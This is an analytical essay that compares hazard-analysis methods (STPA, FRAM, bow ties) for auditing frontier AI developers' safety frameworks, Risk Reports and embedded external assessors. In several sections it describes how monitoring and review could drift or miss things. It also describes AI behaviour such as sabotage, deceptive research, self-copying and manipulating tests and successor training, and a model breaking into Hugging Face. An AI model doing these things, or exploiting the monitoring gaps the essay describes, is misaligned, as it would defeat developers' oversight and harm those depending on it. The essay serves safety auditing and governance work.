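The example shows only how the method works, because it is easy to identify a hazard after it has caused an accident. Leveson considers a comparison at a fertiliser plant the most scientific so far. An expert HAZOP team missed a hazard that later caused a fire at the plant, while an STPA team that did not know about the fire identified it.

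### Reading safety frameworks as plans for control

Researchers began applying STPA to frontier AI in 2025. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method's four steps to an AI agent that does research inside a company and might leak its secrets. Mylius concluded that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss, and proposed using it to complement existing frameworks or check their coverage. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts to help analysts consider how AI could cause a loss of control at each point in a control loop. It covers one simple type of loop and leaves open whether the approach would work for AI at or beyond human level. These papers show that analysts can carry out STPA on AI systems, but not that they would find more with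 it than with a good bow tie.

The most ambitious attempt, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026), analyses an imaginary AI developer whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. It examines how people at the company could lose the ability to check, undo or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

They considered the barrier analysts' tools but decided not to use them. They argued that bow ties and fault trees trace disasters to the failure of individual parts and need a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control might not have. HAZOP assumes that the design intent is clear and that there is no adversary. They also ruled out estimating probabilities, because there is no agreed way to divide loss of control into steps and no catastrophic case has occurred.

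Carlucci and colleagues make a good point about gradual loss, since the top event of a bow tie is by definition a single moment. The rest of their argument is less convincing. A threat on a bow tie need not be a failed part, and for AI misuse it is usually a person with a goal. One of the methods they chose also rests on the same assumption as HAZOP, that there is no adversary.

One of the three methods they used instead was *Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis* (STECA), which Cody Fleming developed in a 2015 MIT thesis for checking designs before anyone builds them. STECA starts from a *concept of operations*, a document that describes who will control a system, what they may do and what information they will get. AI developers do not publish one, but their safety frameworks, risk reports and model documentation, together with the laws they must follow, contain much of the same information.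 Carlucci and colleagues combined these sources into a concept of operations for the imaginary company, then made a table of control relationships. Each row lists a controller, a command, the thing it controls and the feedback the controller receives. Where the sources did not specify one of these, they wrote "absent" rather than guess.

The table has 21 rows, and it led them to about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. The public documents were fairly detailed about monitoring, code review and access controls. The gaps there were mostly about quantity, such as whether human reviewers have time to check as much code as the agent writes. The documents were much vaguer about who makes and maintains the rules. Four jobs had no named person or team to do them:

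- maintaining the policy on which sensitive systems the AI may use
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the summaries that California requires
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

Carlucci and colleagues claim only that an outsider cannot tell who does these jobs, not that nobody does them. They found a similar gap in what the documents say about the technical safeguards. The documents describe the mechanisms that enforce limits on the agent but not who writes those limits, so several small relaxations could add up without anyone being responsible for noticing.

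Carlucci and colleagues also found that a senior safety officer may allow temporary internal use of a model before its audit is complete, but they could find no matching authority to narrow a deployment. Their table weakens this finding a little, because another row lets the same officer "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. Still, nobody has the job of withdrawing permission quickly after things go wrong, which is much the same gap as the unassigned power to pause.

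Because the company is a composite, these findings cannot be attributed to any one developer. A real company's documents could easily be worse, since the composite may include a control that only one developer describes. The documents could also have improved, since the analysis used version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which has been revised several times since.

Carlucci and colleagues also used STPA, on a simpler picture of the company in which the controllers are a safety team, a software engineer and the AI agent. One of their eight hazards is that the safeguards do not match what the model can do, as was the case at OpenAI when its model broke into Hugging Face. One unsafe control action is that the safety team stops the agent too late. This could happen even with competent staff and working equipment, for example because the approval procedure is slow or the warning is waiting in a queue.

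### Four ways for safeguards to weaken

STPA looks for unsafe commands. To examine whether sensible everyday behaviour could also lead to trouble, Carlucci and colleagues used Erik Hollnagel's *Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (FRAM). A FRAM analyst lists the activities in a job, marks the dependencies between them, and asks what happens if several vary at once, each within its normal range. Carlucci and colleagues found four patterns that could gradually weaken control over the agent.

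They call the broadest one *correlated control drift*. A company's policies affect how engineers use the agent, what the agent may do, how reviewers check its code and when monitors raise an alert. Over time, engineers get exceptions to the access rules. Someone deletes monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The review requirements stay the same while the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but all of them respond to the same pressures, such as the wish to work faster and deal with fewer false alarms. The safeguards therefore weaken together, and a problem that gets past one becomes more likely to get past the others.

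The other patterns are narrower. When the company switches to a new model, the agent changes immediately, but the monitoring is still set up for the old one. As the agent writes more of the company's code, tests and documentation, its earlier work becomes the standard for judging its later work, so any systematic bias can end up in the tests that should catch it. Human reviewers read the agent's explanation together with its code, which makes them likely to confirm the explanation rather than judge the code. Giving them more time would not solve this, because careful readers are influenced too.

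These patterns are plausible, but nobody has yet shown that they occur. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public descriptions of how people are supposed to work. The method also assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately tries to avoid control. Carlucci and colleagues stress that other analysts could reasonably have drawn the system differently and found other hazards. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios and patterns, and regard the results as candidates for a developer to check.

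Leveson might not endorse this part of the work. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) contrasts her approach with Safety-II, a school of thought founded by Hollnagel that studies how work normally goes right. The systems theorists agree that broken parts explain too little, but disagree on what to study instead.

### Can a bow tie show the same problems?

Many of these findings fit on a bow tie once somebody has made them.

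| Finding | How a barrier analyst would record it |
|---|---|
| Nobody has the job of pausing a model | A barrier that cannot decide, and has no owner |
| Nobody maintains the access policy | A missing degradation control |
| The safety team stops the agent too late | A barrier that is too slow to be effective |
| A new model arrives before the monitoring is ready | A degradation factor, with a new test after each upgrade as the control |
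| The agent's own work becomes the standard for checking it | A barrier that is not independent of the threat |
| Reviewers rely on the agent's explanation | A barrier that is not independent of the threat |
| All the safeguards drift together | A degradation factor on every barrier at once |

The first row should worry systems theorists, because a power to pause with nobody to use it is an incomplete barrier, and an auditor who followed the ordinary rules would have noticed it. The auditor would first need to put the power to pause on the diagram, but STECA also starts from what the documents mention, so neither method has a clear advantage here.

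Correlated drift is different. An analyst can write "pressure to work faster" beside every barrier, but the drawing gives no way to tell how far the barriers have moved or what the combined effect is. Suppose a pathway has four barriers, each with a probability of failure on demand of 0.1. If their failures are independent, a threat gets through all four once in 10,000 attempts. Now suppose a year of small compromises raises each probability to 0.3. The threat gets through

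0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081

of the time, or about once in 123 attempts, which is 81 times as often. An auditor using layers of protection analysis, which works to the nearest power of ten, would still enter 0.1 for each barrier and would report no change. The real result could be even worse, because barriers that weaken for the same reasons may start to miss the same things. No barrier has disappeared and none has clearly failed, so there is no date on which an auditor would draw an empty line.

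Redrawing the bow tie every few months would help only if the auditor also remeasured each barrier. Barrier analysts can fairly say that their method has always included measuring performance, since a barrier must be auditable. If so, the dispute is partly about what an audit includes. A one-time check of a published framework will miss drift whichever method the auditor uses, including STECA.

### How barrier analysts reply

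Barrier analysts also object that Leveson attacks a crude version of their theory. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, defends Reason's Swiss cheese model against her claim that it reinvents the old picture of accidents as falling dominoes. Unlike a falling domino, a failed barrier in Reason's model does not cause the next one to fail. Many of the holes in the barriers also result from managers' decisions, which are the systemic causes that Leveson accuses Reason of ignoring. Hopkins finds nothing wrong with Leveson's own approach and calls it "very similar to Reason's".

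Hopkins is right about Reason's theory, but his defence is less helpful for bow ties, because a drawing of barriers on lines can easily leave out the managers, and he admits that the popular version of the cheese diagram does not show where the holes come from. He also argues that an accident would not have happened if any one barrier had worked as intended. At Moerdijk, however, the system that closed the line to the flare worked as intended and contributed to the explosion.

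A more practical reply is to use both methods. Leveson leaves room for this. In her analysis of the Moerdijk explosion, she writes that the biggest problem with a chain of events "is what it omits", and she keeps such chains as a special case within her own model. From the barrier side, Slater and Hill proposed extending the bow tie with ideas from systems analysis in *Building Nonlinear, Systemic Bow Ties, Using Functional Barriers* (2024). In *Ontology-driven Integration of System-Theoretic Process Analysis and Model-Based Safety Analysis*, Chopart, Vidalie and De Bossoreille use software to pick out the STPA scenarios that involve failures and pass them to a conventional failure analysis.

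For an AI developer, a combined audit could start by using STPA to identify possible causes and show who controls what. The auditors would then put the causes on a bow tie and test the barriers against each one. They would also need to ask whether each barrier could make another pathway more dangerous, a question that neither the bow tie nor its three tests covers.

*Comparison of STPA and Bow-tie Method Outcomes in the Development and Testing* (2019) applied both methods in a small trial on an automated water system for growing plants. The bow tie had 29 barriers. STPA produced 204 possible causes and 94 countermeasures, including some for hazards with no visible connection to any of the barriers. The bow tie made it easier to distinguish preventing an accident from recovering after one. STPA's longer list isn't necessarily better, and someone has to decide which of the 204 causes matter.

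A weakness of the systems approach as an audit method is that it can produce a long list of scenarios with no ranking. Carlucci and colleagues generated about 250 loss scenarios from a diagram with only three controllers. They grouped these into about 30 types but did not rank them, because they had no data on how likely or severe each one was. A developer that received such a list could spend months on minor problems while a pathway with no barrier went unaddressed. A bow tie diagram also lacks good numbers for AI, but it shows which pathways have no barrier.

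### A fair trial

Both sides could test their claims on one developer. Two teams with similar experience would get the same documents, interviews and number of hours. One would draw bow-tie diagrams, using HAZOP to find the causes, and the other would use STECA and STPA. An independent panel would withhold the company's records of past incidents and near misses from both teams until they had reported. The panel would then count how many of the incidents each team had anticipated, and how many of that team's other findings the company's engineers confirmed as real.

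Experience matters because, as Leveson notes, published comparisons have often matched HAZOP experts against STPA beginners. The teams should also do the exercise twice, first with only the published framework and then with access to internal records. If the barrier team does badly only in the first round, the problem is mostly the documents. If it still misses hazards from conflicting commands or missing feedback even with the internal records, Leveson is right about the method. Her case would be weaker if the barrier team found the unassigned jobs and slow responses with its ordinary tests.

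The trial would not show whether safeguards drift together, which would take a year or more of measurements. Carlucci and colleagues suggest several measures a developer could track, including the share of agent activity it monitors, the time from an alert to a response, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the access rules. If safeguards do drift together, most of these measures should get worse at the same time during busy periods. As with a full bow tie diagram, the developer would publish only summaries and give the exact figures to an auditor in confidence.

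## The developers' case: arguing safety model by model instead of fixing barriers in advance

Anthropic's first safety framework, from September 2023, contained the kind of detail that barrier analysts ask for. It set 1% as the share of computing power to spend on drawing out a model's abilities during testing, and it called for a sixfold margin of scale between the tested models and the dangerous level. Anthropic dropped both figures a year later. It admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin, and that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence.

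### Why developers want flexibility

Developers expect much the same to happen to any test or safeguard they promise years ahead. Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on either. Its record supports this. The 2023 policy called for stronger safeguards once a model reached a set level of ability to replicate and adapt without human help, but by October 2024 Anthropic had decided that this level did not call for them. It has also reworded its threshold for automated research twice since February 2026, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

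OpenAI had a worse surprise when its unreleased model broke into Hugging Face. Constantin quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying, "For AI, you should expect the unexpected." The company now runs classifiers on the internal activity of its most capable models as they produce each token (a word or part of a word). It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and the classifiers add about 20% to the computing required. Most of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023, and a list of safeguards from that time would probably not have included these classifiers.

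Barrier analysts can reasonably reply that a bow-tie diagram only has to state what a barrier does. In 2023 an auditor could have asked for a barrier that detects and stops dangerous behaviour by models inside the company, without knowing how anyone would build it. Developers may need freedom to choose the mechanism later, but that doesn't justify leaving the threat pathway without a barrier in the diagram.

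Their other main argument is about competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI takes a similar view. A summary of one of its posts, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), reports that the company wants shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before going further, because a lab that holds back alone can lose ground. The proposal does not specify the exact threshold.

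Competition is a stronger argument against promising to pause than for leaving a pathway without a barrier, because many barriers burden a developer far less than a pause would. OpenAI can still compete even though its monitoring uses a lot of computing power (20%).

### How Anthropic's policy has worked since version 3.0

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recounts that earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised a pause if the required safeguards were not ready in time. Since February 2026, the policy's recommendations for the whole industry have called for "a strong argument" at each threshold instead of a fixed set of controls. Anthropic's own plans are more concrete for some threats than for others. For known chemical and biological weapons, it plans to keep classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, along with access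 controls and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. For misaligned AI systems, it plans to describe the models, the monitoring and the level of risk in its Risk Reports.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Both promises depend on knowing what competitors are doing, and Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not know enough.

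Anthropic publicly grades its progress on the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. One goal is to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two early goals, which were to launch a set of ambitious security research projects and to finish an internal report on data retention. It also says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot reach it.

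Risk Reports are the core of the new system. Each one must cover:

- how the company chose which threats to assess
- what its tests found about each model's abilities and behaviour
- which safeguards are in place and how well they work
- how much risk remains, and why the benefits justify it

The reports cover public models, as well as internal models that pose significantly more risk than earlier ones. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. If Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because competitors' models pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. Anthropic also promises to keep its safeguards as the report describes them or to disclose noteworthy changes, usually in the next report.

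Anthropic must get an external review of a report if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions. A reviewer with no financial interest in the company then gets a nearly complete copy, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also require a review of all or part of a report, though that review may be private. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports.

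### The same points at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's current framework keeps more of the older form. The company promises not to deploy a model that reaches its High threshold until it has "sufficiently" minimised the risks, and at the Critical threshold it requires safeguards during development too. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends what counts as sufficient, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

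The model reports that OpenAI writes under its governance framework are roughly equivalent to the Risk Report. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* notes that the company must consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. The reports cover models that OpenAI has released and, OpenAI says, "in some cases" models it uses internally, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight.

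Google DeepMind also waits until a model reaches a critical level before choosing safeguards. When it introduced the third version of its framework in September 2025, it said it reviews a safety case before releasing any such model. It extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A *safety case* is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It has a claim, an argument for the claim, and evidence for each step of the argument. At the petrol depot with three safeguards, the claim might be that the tank will overflow no more than once in 100,000 years. The argument is that an overflow would require three independent safeguards to fail together, and the evidence is a set of test records. When the auditor finds that two of the safeguards share a gauge, the argument fails, even though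 every test record is accurate.

Safety engineers have used safety cases for decades. Britain began requiring them for offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha inquiry, and operators often include bow-tie diagrams in their safety cases. A developer can therefore use both, with the bow tie supplying part of the safety case's argument.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends safety cases as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further and calls for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". It doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex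 behaviour appears at each level of capability.

### Risk reports as pathway audits

Sabotage risk reports are the closest thing developers publish to a pathway audit. They assess how a model might secretly work against the people using it. Anthropic wrote a pilot report in 2025, then promised one for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5 because its judgments about whether a model had crossed the research threshold were becoming too subjective. In these reports, Anthropic examines specific routes to harm, such as a model deliberately doing poor safety research, planting hidden flaws that help a later model, or copying itself to outside computers. It argues that each route is unlikely. In the pilot, it concluded that the overall risk was very low but not negligible.

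These arguments may rely on facts that a barrier analyst would not count as barriers. Anthropic's policy lists four kinds of support for a case about misaligned models:

| Support for the argument | How a barrier analyst would treat it |
|---|---|
| The model cannot carry out serious sabotage unnoticed | A reason to expect fewer serious attempts |
| The model shows no tendency to deceive or sabotage | A reason to expect fewer attempts |
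| Restricted access and code review | A barrier, if it passes the tests |
| Monitoring of the model's behaviour | A barrier, if somebody can act on an alert in time |

The first two rows lower f₀, the frequency of the initiating event in the formula for layers of protection analysis, and the other two provide barriers. A developer can therefore argue honestly that a pathway with no barrier is safe enough because the model will rarely initiate it.

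The weakness of such an argument is that it depends entirely on one judgment. Suppose one developer believes its model would attempt sabotage once in 1,000 years and adds no barrier. Another assumes one attempt every ten years and adds a barrier that fails once in 100 attempts. Both expect one successful sabotage in 1,000 years. If both models actually attempt sabotage every year, the first developer suffers it every year and the second once in a century. Anthropic acknowledges the problem when it warns that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

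Outside reviewers have found faults in these arguments. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly. But in May, METR (2026) concluded that the automated research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its size, framing and broad questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before automating it fully, which in a bow tie diagram would be a missing pathway.

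### Assessors inside the companies

A reviewer who sees only a finished report depends on what the company chose to include, and one who tests only a finished model is similarly limited. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company procedures, such as whether the monitors cover every deployment.

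In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", citing the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and named four organisations.

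| Company | Assessor | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, six people | Assess risks, with access like an employee's |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research, six people for four months | Find out whether models try to subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice |
| OpenAI | METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI | Transluce, for six weeks | Judge how well internal tests capture behaviour such as deception |
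| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can redact non-public information. It heavily redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that material had been removed and which findings depended on it.

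Even so, inside access revealed more than Anthropic's public Risk Report from August, which stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private version's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

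OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further restriction on Apollo Research, which cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This restriction could matter a good deal for a barrier audit, because asking staff is often the quickest way to learn that nobody has the job of pausing a model, and it is hard to prove from documents that a job does not exist.

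Some critics doubt that embedded assessors are a real check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, it has close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Bank supervisors, by contrast, have legal authority. METR addresses general concerns about its independence with a conflict-of-interest policy, and it relies on donations for its funding. Its willingness to contradict Anthropic in public is better evidence of independence. That answers the charge that METR would be too friendly, but not that it lacks power, because it can report a pathway with no barrier but cannot make anyone add one.

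### Finding hazards before arguing about them

Safety engineers object that nobody can make a safety argument about a hazard they have not thought of. British law requires an offshore operator's safety case to show that the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident. Under Anthropic's policy, a Risk Report need only explain how the company chose which threats to cover. A report can therefore deal convincingly with every threat pathway it lists and still omit an important one. Mylius's STPA study is directly relevant because the research agent it examined came from a published sketch of a safety case.

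Developers answer that no search for pathways can be complete either, when a model's abilities are hard to predict. They are right, but this uncertainty also weakens their own arguments, because a claim that the overall risk is low must also hold for pathways nobody has listed. A developer could partly answer the objection by committing in advance to a search method and to reporting every pathway with no barrier, at least to its assessors. It could still choose the barriers later.

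### What flexibility costs in accountability

The old promise to pause gave outsiders a fairly clear question to ask: were the required safeguards in place when the model reached the next level? It is much harder to check whether an argument is "strong". Anthropic admits that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to judge the arguments of all frontier developers. For now, Anthropic's own executives judge its arguments. The problem extends beyond one company because, as GovAI points out, these frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Where the law holds developers to their own frameworks, vaguer wording leaves regulators with less to enforce.

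Altman's promise shows how much can depend on details that a company fills in later. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily let in credible assessors and hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access, but he concludes that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as much more restrictive than the pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord, and did not mention Altman's.

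Precise promises also have drawbacks. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months, and the company found that this schedule led its teams to put frequency ahead of quality. In 2024 it reported finishing one round three days late. The delay hardly mattered for safety, but because the deadline was fixed, the company had indisputably missed it.

The current policy still makes promises of this kind. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, disclose each redaction, and commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. That review covers procedure and not "substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its argument on time without examining whether any barrier described in it works.

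## Do audits find the pathways that lack a barrier?

Outside groups have graded AI safety frameworks since 2024, but none appears to have published a full barrier audit. Their ratings measure more broadly how well a company has written down its approach to risk.

### Grading what companies promise

The most detailed rating is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI. It scores all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention a criterion, and 100% means it meets the highest standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "may consider".

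| Area | Median score | Best company | Score for copying the best company on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

OpenAI came a close second overall with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company could triple the median score using only practices that its competitors have already written into their frameworks, so the low scores are not just a result of impossible standards. (SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.)

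No company scored above 10% for having a process to find new kinds of risk, which is among the lowest results. Amazon and G42 suggest that their testing might reveal some, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the twelve companies describes a deliberate search. This is probably the most important result for barrier analysts, because their diagrams cover only known pathways. Stelling and colleagues also found safeguards against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped". Companies mostly described directions for research instead of safeguards.

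Even a high score would not show that every pathway has a barrier. The criteria measure whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can score well for having capability thresholds and still set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. Averaging also hides gaps. A framework with excellent procedures for biological threats and cyberattacks but no mention of sabotage by a model would lose marks on only some of the 65 criteria, even though a single pathway without a barrier can account for nearly all the risk.

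The scores are also out of date. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, before version 3.0 replaced its required safeguards with arguments and plans. The Future of Life Institute's newer *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) uses evidence up to June 3. It describes the frameworks as fuller than before but with "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. According to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, and none of the nine companies earned better than a C+. The index combines frameworks with transparency, documented harms and other evidence, so its grades are even less useful for judging any one pathway.

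Raters can also disagree sharply. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%). AI Lab Watch, another rating project, also gives Google DeepMind 20% but gives Meta only 5%. The ratings differ mainly because SaferAI read only the frameworks, and Meta's is more explicit about threat scenarios and monitoring, while other raters also count safety research and reports on particular models. Both ratings may be accurate, but neither shows which company has more pathways without a barrier.

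Graders would probably still disagree somewhat even if they all read the same documents. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) suggests Delphi studies, in which experts grade a framework, discuss their reasons in a workshop and then revise their grades. Comparing their initial grades would show how much the experts disagreed. SaferAI's researchers instead reviewed one another's scores until few disagreements remained, so the published scores do not show how much two people scoring separately would have differed.

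### Four pathways through three frameworks

The audit below is illustrative, and it is the author's own reading rather than a published assessment. It covers Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and *Frontier Governance Framework*, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1. It follows four pathways, each with its own top event:

- A small group seeks help with a weapon through a company's product. The top event is the model giving dangerous help.
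- A state steals a model's weights and misuses them. The top event is a copy leaving the company's control.
- A misaligned model used inside the company distorts the evidence about its successor. The top event is the company accepting the false evidence.
- Somebody uses a model to manipulate the public on a large scale. The top event is the campaign reaching people.

Each cell in the table has one of four marks. "Specified barrier" means the text commits the company to a safeguard and gives a reasonable idea of how the company would detect the problem, decide and act. "Future plan" covers goals, examples, and safeguards the company has yet to choose. "Someone else's task" means the text relies on governments or other outsiders, and "nothing" means it offers no safeguard. The marks are based only on what each text says, so a specified barrier could still turn out to be too weak.

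| Pathway | Side of the top event | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons help through a product | Before | Specified barrier | Future plan | Future plan |
| Weapons help through a product | After | Someone else's task | Specified barrier | Future plan |
| Theft of weights by a state | Before | Future plan | Specified barrier | Future plan |
| Theft of weights by a state | After | Someone else's task | Someone else's task | Future plan |
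| Misaligned model inside the company | Before | Future plan | Future plan | Future plan |
| Misaligned model inside the company | After | Future plan | Future plan | Future plan |
| Manipulation of the public | Before | Nothing | Someone else's task | Future plan |
| Manipulation of the public | After | Nothing | Specified barrier | Future plan |

Only four of the 24 cells contain a specified barrier, and no company has one on both sides of the same top event. Three companies and four pathways make twelve combinations, and in eight of them the framework specifies no barrier on either side.

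Google DeepMind's column is uniform because its framework lets the company choose safeguards once a model reaches a critical level. The marks after the top event are generous, since the framework allows a safeguard there but doesn't commit the company to one.

On the weapons pathway, the audit credits Anthropic with a barrier before the top event because Anthropic promises to maintain its classifiers. Once the model has given dangerous help, Anthropic's policy relies on governments. For novel weapons, Anthropic plans to identify the most concerning threat pathways and give policymakers recommendations for early detection and response.

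OpenAI's marks on this pathway are the other way round. The OpenAI *Preparedness Framework* forbids the release of a model at the High threshold until its safeguards are sufficient. In an appendix, OpenAI suggests possible safeguards, including automatic blocking of unsafe requests, but warns that the list is not definitive. The framework therefore commits OpenAI to a decision before release, but not to a particular barrier. For incidents after release, OpenAI's governance framework describes teams that investigate and contain incidents flagged by automated monitoring, employees or users. This has all the parts of a barrier, although closing an account cannot remove what a group has already learned.

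The marks for theft show how an audit can reward vagueness. Anthropic says what security it thinks is needed against the strongest attackers, roughly level 4 of the five levels defined by the research institute RAND, but only in its recommendations for the whole industry. For itself, the company promises research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, and its current ASL-3 security standard excludes insiders whom a state has compromised. OpenAI gets a better mark because it requires definite controls for models at the High threshold, including encryption, separated networks and round-the-clock monitoring. It does not state how strong an attacker these controls must stop. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, similarly criticises the framework's safeguard sections for generally giving no level of assurance. If the audit required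 a barrier to match a named attacker, OpenAI's mark would drop to "future plan" as well.

After a theft, the companies can do little themselves. OpenAI promises to help improve cyberdefence and pandemic preparedness, and Anthropic's recommendations to policymakers might also help. These may be the only mitigations available, but they depend on institutions that neither company controls.

No framework specifies a barrier against a misaligned model inside the company, which fits SaferAI's finding about loss of control. Anthropic describes this threat clearly, warning that models used within AI companies could manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence about their safety. Its plan for the threshold covering this threat relies on Risk Reports, which can only describe a barrier. The Roadmap's goal of logging and searching all critical development work would come closer to being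 a barrier, but it belongs to the threshold for automated research.

OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment in large internal deployments, but its main table lists this requirement under the High threshold for cybersecurity. At the High threshold for AI self-improvement, where the model would be doing much more of the company's research, the table requires only security controls. A separate table lists a safeguards report on misalignment as a possible response for any model that reaches the High threshold and can act independently for long periods. An auditor would need to ask OpenAI how the two tables relate.

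An outsider might still notice false evidence that a company has already accepted. Anthropic requires external review in some circumstances, and OpenAI may ask third parties to test a model. Testing the successor again would be the better safeguard, because reviewers who only read the company's report could be misled by the same evidence.

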